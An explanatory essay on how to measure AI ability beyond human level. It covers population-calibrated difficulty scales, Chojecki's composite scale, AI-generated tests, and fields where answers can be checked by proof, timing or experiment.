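Statistical methods such as those used in Epoch's index and the study of AI transcripts can extend a scale after individual benchmarks saturate, but they mainly compare models with other models. A talk at Keio University, "Measuring Above-Human Intelligence", proposed a scale in which each level of difficulty corresponds to the share of the world's population that would succeed. Items from school tests and reasoning benchmarks would calibrate the scale. Since the people who took those tests don't represent the world, a language model would estimate how everyone else would have done.

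Such a scale would be easier to interpret than a percentage on an arbitrary exam, but it would be least reliable at the top levels, which matter most for testing superintelligence. Random samples usually miss the best people, so those levels would depend almost entirely on the language model's estimates. Levels beyond one person in 8 billion also wouldn't correspond to any share of living people, since only about 8 billion are alive. The abstract describes a method and reports no results.

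Composite scales combine many abilities into one number. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, uses ten, including planning, memory, control of a body and economic output. He converts each raw result *r* to

x = (r − L) ÷ (U − L), limited to the range from 0 to 1

where L is a strong existing baseline and U is a target, such as the performance of an expert team. A weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, then penalises uneven systems. With equal weights, nine scores of 1 and one of 0.1 give 0.79, where an ordinary average would give 0.91. One score of zero makes the total zero, so a brilliant mathematician without a body would fail completely.

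Because scores are capped at 1, a system that only matches the expert team gets the same score as one that is far better. Chojecki also measures how quickly a system improves itself per unit of resources. This measure could keep rising after the other scores reach 1, but fast improvement from a low level isn't superintelligence. To test for a margin over expert groups, which Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires, the tester has to remove the cap. But then a score of 4 for economic output would cancel out a score of 0.25 for planning. Requiring the margin on every ability separately would be better, though someone would still have to find and pay the expert teams.

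An AI could also write new tests as fast as other AIs master the old ones. This works best when it can start from the answer. For example, it can multiply two large prime numbers and ask another system to recover them from the product. The difficulty can rise without limit and the answer key is always right, but the test is a weak measure of general intelligence. If the AI instead writes essay questions and marks the answers itself, people have no obvious way to check its judgement.

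### Where checking is easier than solving

Formal mathematics is best suited to measuring ability beyond our own, because a computer can check a proof that no person could have found. Software comes close when the goal is a measurable quantity, such as running time. Anyone can time two programs that do the same job, even if they don't understand why one is faster. Checking that the faster program gives the right result on every input is harder, unless someone also supplies a formal proof.

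Chemists and engineers can check an answer by experiment. They can test whether a new catalyst works without following the reasoning that led to it, but each trial takes time and money. A few striking successes could show that a system is very good without showing how much further its ability extends. The conditions in which a system is used can also hide the extent of its ability. Self-driving cars obey speed limits, as Manheim notes, so their accident record can't show whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

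Testing a machine's medical advice is slower, and patients bear the risk. If 5% of patients died under doctors' treatment and 4% under a machine's, a trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Doctors would also have to give treatments they thought were wrong, and an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to approve the trial. The trials that are hardest to approve are also the most useful, because if doctors already agreed with the machine's advice, its patients would do no better than theirs.

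Many important decisions can't be tested this way. A country adopts one constitution at a time, and decades later historians still disagree about whether another would have worked better. A philosophical argument may never be settled by observation. In these cases we have only human judgement, which is no more reliable here than an engineer's judgement of an unfamiliar bridge design.

Evidence from fields where answers can be checked automatically may not carry over to fields where they can't. A system could prove theorems that no mathematician can and still give ordinary advice about a constitution. Developers use automatic checks to train models as well as to test them, so models probably improve fastest at the work that is easiest to check.
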